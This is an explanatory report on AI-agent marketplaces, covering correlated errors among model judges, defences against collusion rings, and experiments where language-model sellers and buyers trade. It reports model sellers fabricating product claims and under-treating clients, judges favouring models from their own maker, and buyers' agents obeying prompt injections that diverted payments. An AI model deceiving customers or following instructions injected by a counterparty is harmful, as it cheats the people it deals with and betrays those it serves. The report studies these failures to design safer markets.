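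Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors were correlated when they chose the better of two answers. A correlation of 0 means one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same cases. The average was 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. A panel of *n* judges with average correlation ρ gives roughly as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges.

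The table applies those correlations to five judges who each err 10% of the time. The last column assumes that all five are equally likely to err on any given case, and that this probability varies between cases according to a beta distribution.

| Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.9% |
| 0.21 | 2.7 | 5.0% |
| 0.56 | 1.5 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.0% |

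A unanimous vote can still be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families gave the equivalent of about two independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The test deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so unanimous verdicts may be more reliable on clearer questions.

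Shared errors can also look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the judge's own maker, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. An honest evaluator could therefore be too generous to a coding agent built on a related model. To check for a private deal, a marketplace could submit the same flawed repair twice, once under the favoured provider's name and once under an unknown name. If the evaluator approves both, it has probably missed the flaw. If it repeatedly approves only the favoured provider's version, the marketplace should investigate.

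### Comparing the defences

| Defence | One operator, many accounts | Separate operators in a ring | Independent agents with one model | Risk for honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Helps if accounts are expensive | Makes private deals unreliable | No help | An evaluator may lack the right expertise |
| Varied models | Little help | Little help | Reduces shared errors | Weaker judges may lower accuracy |
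| Transaction screening | Finds linked accounts | Finds loops and mutual ratings | May mistake them for a ring | False accusations |
| Rewards for informants | No help | Give partners a reason to confess | Nothing to report | Invented evidence |
| Delayed payment | Ties up the money for fake sales | Ties up the money for fake sales | Allows time to find errors | Providers wait for their income |

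Using different models as judges works best when they differ in strength as well as maker. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. But a mixed panel of 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. For a coding job, a program that runs agreed tests may be a better addition than another language model because it doesn't share the models' biases.

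Transaction screening looks for payment loops, shared funding and repetitive ratings like those Xiong and colleagues found. Nobody can calculate its false-positive rate from the ledger alone, because the ledger doesn't show who owns the accounts.

Even a fairly accurate screen would flag many honest agents. If 50 of 1,000 agents belong to rings, and the screen catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it flags 40 ring members and about 48 honest agents. Slashing every flagged agent automatically would cost an honest repairer $200 on average per screening, since it would have a 5% chance of losing its $3,940 stake and $60 of reputation. A flag should therefore lead to an investigation rather than an immediate penalty.

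Rewards for informants can turn members of a ring against one another. Suppose an evaluator earns $55 from each skimped repair it approves, and the market offers an informant immunity and $1,970, half of the partner's stake. The evaluator earns more by confessing unless it expects to approve at least 36 more such repairs. But a single operator posing as both parties could report itself and recover half of the forfeited stake. The market would also need evidence that the accuser could not have invented, such as messages signed by the partner. None of the experiments described above tested such rewards.

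Delaying payment stops a ring from reusing the same money within minutes. If the market holds every payment for 30 days, faking 66 repairs in a month ties up $13,200, which costs the ring about $108 at a 10% annual cost of capital. A 5% commission would cost it more, $660, but the delay also gives investigators a month to spot the pattern. An honest repairer loses about $1.64 per job by waiting. The delay hardly affects a ring that sells exchange rates, because 66 fake lookups tie up only 66 cents.

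### Honest groups that resemble a ring

Specialists often deal with one another because few other firms do what they need. A firm that repairs payment pages might buy security tests from a second firm, which buys card-network data from a third, which hires the first when its own payment page breaks. Their payments form a loop, and they may rate one another highly because all three are good at their work.

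Different services that share infrastructure can look as suspicious as identities registered in bulk. Xiong and colleagues traced 605 identities on Base to one contract belonging to the Olas platform, but each identity represented a different service.

Unrelated buyers may also make the same choices without any contact. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players win by choosing the same option without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, and groups from one model family did better still. One model often picked whichever option came first in a shuffled list. If buyers' agents did this with a market catalogue, the provider listed first could suddenly get a lot of business without anyone having arranged it.

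To separate specialists from a ring, an investigator can remove the ratings that group members give each other and check the ratings from outside customers. Payments to genuine specialists should also vary with the work, whereas a ring that recycles money may pass on the same amount each time. If a new specialist group has no outside customers yet, the market can ignore its internal ratings and treat its members as newcomers, without taking anyone's stake.

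## Testing market rules with AI buyers and sellers

Before opening a market, a designer can run a trial version in which language models play the buyers and sellers, and see who cheats. In a trial market for payment-page repairs, the designer could plant the bugs and would then know which repairs were good, which operators of real marketplaces rarely know. The designer would run the market several times with ratings alone and several times with ratings plus a deposit, keeping the models, prices and instructions the same. The designer would then compare how many bad repairs buyers paid for, how much each side gained, and how often the rules punished an honest seller.

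It also helps to work out beforehand what a seller interested only in profit would do under each rule. If the models behave differently, the result may reflect their tendencies more than the rule.

Four experiments have taken this approach. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated marketplace called TruthMarketTwin to test whether warrants, in which sellers stake money on a claim, improve on ratings. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies credence services such as repairs. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies CARP, a penalty based on customer complaints. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) examines how sellers' tricks affect buyers' agents.

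| Experiment | Models | Runs per condition | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 | Warrants, financial pressure | Warrants reduced fraud, but hardly at all in a price war |
| Erlei and Meub | GPT-5.1 | 50 single-round or 15 repeated markets | Liability, verifiable work, private reputation, sellers' goals | Sellers' goals largely determined fraud |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 in the main tests | Penalty formulas, a reminder after each penalty | The penalty cut liars' sales; the reminder cut lying |
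| Bansal and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Gemini models, plus small open models | 5 | False claims, injected instructions, order of offers | Some models fell for tricks; nearly all favoured the first offer |

### Ratings with and without warrants

In TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller who passed off a poor product as a good one made $6 instead of $4, and the buyer lost $4.

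A seller could back the claim that a product was good with a warrant, an $8 stake. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. Lying under a warrant earns the seller an extra $2 but risks the $8, so it becomes unprofitable once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

Adding warrants to ratings cut counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13% to 3% of all sales. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' gains rose from $776 to $1,485. With only five runs under each rule, the reduction of 31.8 counterfeits has a margin of error of about 26, so warrants probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

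This test could not fairly measure the effect of ratings, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale and a bad rating never lost a seller any customers. A seller interested only in profit would have spent its $18 budget on nine poor products, sold them all as good and earned $54 a round, compared with $16 from four honest sales. GPT-4o cheated far less than that, perhaps because it was told that good ratings might attract buyers. The baseline was also unstable. In a separate batch of ratings-only runs, sellers listed 131.6 counterfeits on average, nearly three times as many.

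The totals also don't appear to include any forfeited warrant stakes, because each of the 14 remaining counterfeits earned its seller the full $6 and cost its buyer the full $4. Sellers may have left warrants off those products, buyers may not have challenged them, or the totals may omit the penalties.

Lei and colleagues then opened a chat channel for sellers and posted bad news in it before trading began.

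| News in the sellers' chat | Counterfeits with ratings only | Counterfeits with warrants too |
|---|---|---|
| No chat and no news | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due in a week | 9.6 | 1.0 |

The researchers suggest that warrants did little in the price war because it reduced honest sellers' profits. But the platform fixed every price, so the price war changed the message without changing the profits available. The difference of 1.8 counterfeits has a margin of error of about 11, too wide to show whether warrants had stopped working. Measuring the difference to within three counterfeits would take about 45 runs under each rule.

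The ratings-only column falls from 45.8 to less than 10, a larger change than any effect of warrants in the table. No runs had the chat without the bad news, so it is unclear whether the chat or the bad news made sellers more honest.

In every round, the researchers also asked sellers in the ratings-only market about five ways to exploit it. Every seller said it would sell poor goods in a final round, and in 63.4% of answers sellers favoured dropping a bad record for a new identity. The wording may have led sellers to these answers, because each question described an exploit and offered it as one of two choices. In the question about identities, the researchers told all sellers that they had many bad reviews for past fraud, whatever their real record. The sellers' actions are better evidence. They wiped their reputations and started again 10.6 times per run, out of 100 turns.

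### Repairs that clients cannot judge

In Erlei and Meub's market, four experts compete for four clients. Each client is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap repair costs the expert $2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and fixes both. A fixed problem is worth $10 to the client. An expert can cheat by giving a big problem the cheap repair (under-treatment), by giving a small problem the expensive repair, or by charging for the expensive repair after doing the cheap one.

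When the market ran for a single round with no rules, clients avoided almost every expert. The exceptions were experts who were instructed to maximise the total gains of both sides and who charged very little. Making experts liable for fixing the problem brought in all the clients, whatever the experts' goals. Many experts still overcharged, but they fixed every problem.

Experts could not avoid this liability because it was built into the game. In practice, a company that hires a coding agent would have to discover a hidden flaw and prove who caused it before it could hold anyone liable. The experiment therefore shows how much guaranteed results are worth to buyers, but not how a market could guarantee them.

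Other markets ran for 16 rounds. In some, clients could recognise experts they had used before but could not see other clients' experiences, a condition called private reputation. In some, the work was verifiable, so experts could charge only for the repair they had done. Erlei and Meub compared the results with an experiment on people that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011, which used almost the same rules. The table gives the share of big problems that received the cheap repair.

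| Experts | Neither rule | Private reputation | Verifiable work | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own profit | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total gains | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Both rules made people more honest, as the studies of human ratings would suggest. Among GPT-5.1 experts, private reputation had small and inconsistent effects on fraud. It raised the four clients' combined gains from $103 to $184 when experts had no stated goal, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when experts pursued their own profit, which is less than the $102 the clients would have earned by staying out of the market.

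Clients mostly chose experts by price and kept using cheap ones despite losing money. Experts who had any clients typically had about three of the four clients, compared with one or two in the human markets. A record of past cheating is little use if the buyer's agent doesn't act on it. The experiment did not test public ratings, which would have warned clients about experts they had never used.

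Verifiable work had mixed effects too. It raised the share of possible gains that people achieved from 13% to 34%, but lowered it from 47% to 9% for GPT-5.1 experts with no stated goal.

A one-line change to an expert's goal affected fraud far more than either rule did. In an open market, the seller's operator writes that line, and the buyer can't read it unless an attestation covers the instructions and the operator publishes them. Publishing attested instructions might be worthwhile for honest operators. In an earlier experiment by Erlei, cited by Erlei and Meub, generous people won business from selfish ones by delegating to a model whose goal clients could see. But generous sellers can lose money. When the work wasn't verifiable, the four experts who aimed for the highest total gains lost about $60 between them over the 16 rounds.

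### Penalties based on complaints

CARP is designed for a marketplace that cannot check sellers' claims and relies only on complaints, some of them mistaken. To test it, Yang and colleagues had AI merchants write listings for products from real brand catalogues. The merchants could add claims such as "organic" to attract buyers. The researchers knew each product's true features, so they could count the invented features, but CARP did not use that information.

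Merchants invented features even when told to be honest. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. However, the same prompts also included instructions that conflicted with honesty. In one version, the merchant was told that its only objective was to beat competitors, and in another it was told to ignore generic disclaimers. The figures therefore show what can happen when an operator asks a merchant both to be honest and to beat competitors, which a real operator might well do.

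Let *r* be a merchant's reputation, from 0 to 1, and *D* the share of buyers who complain. After each round, CARP lowers the merchant's reputation by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

*c* sets the overall severity, and τ is the complaint rate that the marketplace forgives. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the marketplace might set τ at 7.5% so that an honest merchant would normally lose nothing. Reputation recovers gradually when complaints stay low.

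The factor 1 + λ*r* makes the penalty heavier for highly rated merchants. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers trust these merchants and complain less often when misled, so each complaint indicates more fraud. With their λ of about 3.6, *c* = 1 and a complaint rate of 10%, a five-star merchant loses almost 0.6 of a star and a one-star merchant loses about 0.2. The beta formula does the opposite, because a long clean record softens the effect of a new complaint. Which formula is right depends on how buyers actually complain, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

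Under CARP, honest merchants kept all of their sales. They kept 89% when the researchers removed the tolerance for mistaken complaints, and 96% under a beta rating. A merchant could try to cheat just enough to stay within the tolerance, but the models that tried this cheated too much and lost their reputations. The researchers calculated that even a perfect attempt would mislead only 2.3% of buyers.

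The tests did not include buyers who lie. A rival could spend a dollar on 100 one-cent lookups from a seller with 900 happy customers, then complain about every lookup. This would raise the seller's complaint rate to 10%, and CARP would punish the honest seller most heavily if it had five stars.

The penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote, but it protected buyers by sending dishonest merchants fewer customers. Merchants became more honest only when the software also added a reflection prompt after their reputation fell. The prompt attributed the fall to the merchant's last listing change and instructed the merchant to reverse it. When the prompt stayed in place for later rounds, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, to 16% and 20%, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. A neutral prompt of similar length, added at the same moments, had almost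 no effect.

Yang and colleagues attribute the change to self-interest, because merchants who lost nothing by lying kept lying. But the note also gave an order, so obedience may explain some of the effect. In an open market, the platform can't add such a note to an agent that somebody else runs. The agent's operator could add it, but one who profits from false claims would leave it out.

### What sways a buyer's agent

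Yang and colleagues also used language models as buyers. They offered four models a choice between an honest listing and a copy with one invented feature, and each model chose the copy at least 80% of the time. The buyers could not check the feature, so it was reasonable to prefer the better description.

In Microsoft's experiment, businesses used cruder tricks. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with businesses' agents, received offers and paid. Some businesses added fake awards to their descriptions, invented thousands of satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injections to tell the customer's agent whom to choose.

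| Buyer's model | Fake credentials and persuasion | Injected instructions | Accepted the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version diverted about half of restaurant payments | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often diverted all payments | 100% |
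| GPT-OSS-20B | Large effect | Often diverted all payments | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | Large effect | Often diverted all payments | 100% |

GPT-4.1's first-offer figure comes from the contractor market, and the other figures come from a web summary, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*. Another model, Qwen3-14B, rarely completed a purchase. The percentages are consistent with about 15 choices per model, so the gap between 60% and 80% may be only three choices.

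The preference for first offers is still too strong to be chance. Most agents paid for the first acceptable offer without waiting to compare it with others. A careless repairer who replies in a second would therefore beat a careful one who reads the code first. A marketplace could prevent this by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them all at once. To counter fake awards, buyers' software could remove any credential that lacks a valid signature before the model reads the description.

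Longer lists of candidates led to worse choices. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to use little reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. This favours giving the agent a short, well-ranked list. A short list also suits Anduin's ratings, which cost far more to manipulate at the top of the list than further down.

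The market had no ratings, and neither side learned from earlier deals. The results therefore show how agents respond to unverified claims, but not whether knowing the other side's bad reputation would have protected them.

### Trials with real money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told a Claude agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

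The company also ran three parallel markets in which the deals did not count. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each person's agent to use either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, when the average price was about $20. One person's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

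People did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Asking owners whether they are satisfied may therefore not reveal that their agents are overpaying. If a weaker agent overpaid for the repair by the same proportion, about 12%, the company would lose roughly $24 and might still rate the provider well.

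Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices in Project Deal, although a change of goal had greatly altered the experts' behavior in Erlei and Meub's market. Those experts could gain by cheating clients who could not judge the work, while Project Deal's participants were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods. Anthropic did not try to make its market adversarial or compare different safeguards, so the project is mainly evidence that agents can bargain.

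Less friendly customers can expose other weaknesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent ran a small office shop and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling goods such as tungsten cubes far below cost. A trial market should include people with a reason to do this.

### Why the results differ

Reputation seems to work in some of these experiments and fail in others partly because bad sellers faced different penalties. CARP's simulated market automatically sent fewer customers to merchants with low reputations. In Erlei and Meub's market, the penalty depended on clients leaving experts who had cheated them, but the clients often stayed. In TruthMarketTwin, buyers bought everything, so no seller could lose sales. To test whether ratings deter fraud, a designer needs to let buyers refuse to buy and check that they do.

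The experiments also differed in what buyers could learn. Buyers in TruthMarketTwin discovered counterfeits on delivery and could challenge each one for $1. That is more like the exchange-rate lookup than the repair, so the success of warrants there is weak evidence that they would work for flaws that stay hidden for a year.

Small simulations are better at finding faults than at predicting how much fraud a real market will have. Five runs can show that some buyers' agents obey instructions hidden in a business's description, but not that a rule will keep fraud below the 4.3% at which the $200 repair stops being worth buying. Repeating runs with one model also doesn't show how other models would behave, and these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. In Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% depending on the model, so changing the model could matter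 more than changing the rule. A rule that helps with several models, at different prices and under different instructions, is more likely to help in a real market.

None of the four simulations let an operator open many accounts and use them to rate itself or attack a rival, which is the threat that makes open markets hardest to protect. A designer could add this threat by giving one agent 50 accounts, a small budget and an instruction to reach the top of the rankings, then measuring how much it spends to get there.

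The designer could follow the simulation with a small pilot that uses real money. If the marketplace bought 68 repairs from randomly chosen providers, inspected them all thoroughly and found none bad, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 4.3% of repairs were bad. The repairs would cost $13,600, and the inspections, at $50 each, another $3,400. A provider planning to build a good record and cheat later would pass the pilot, so the marketplace would have to keep inspecting random jobs after it opened.
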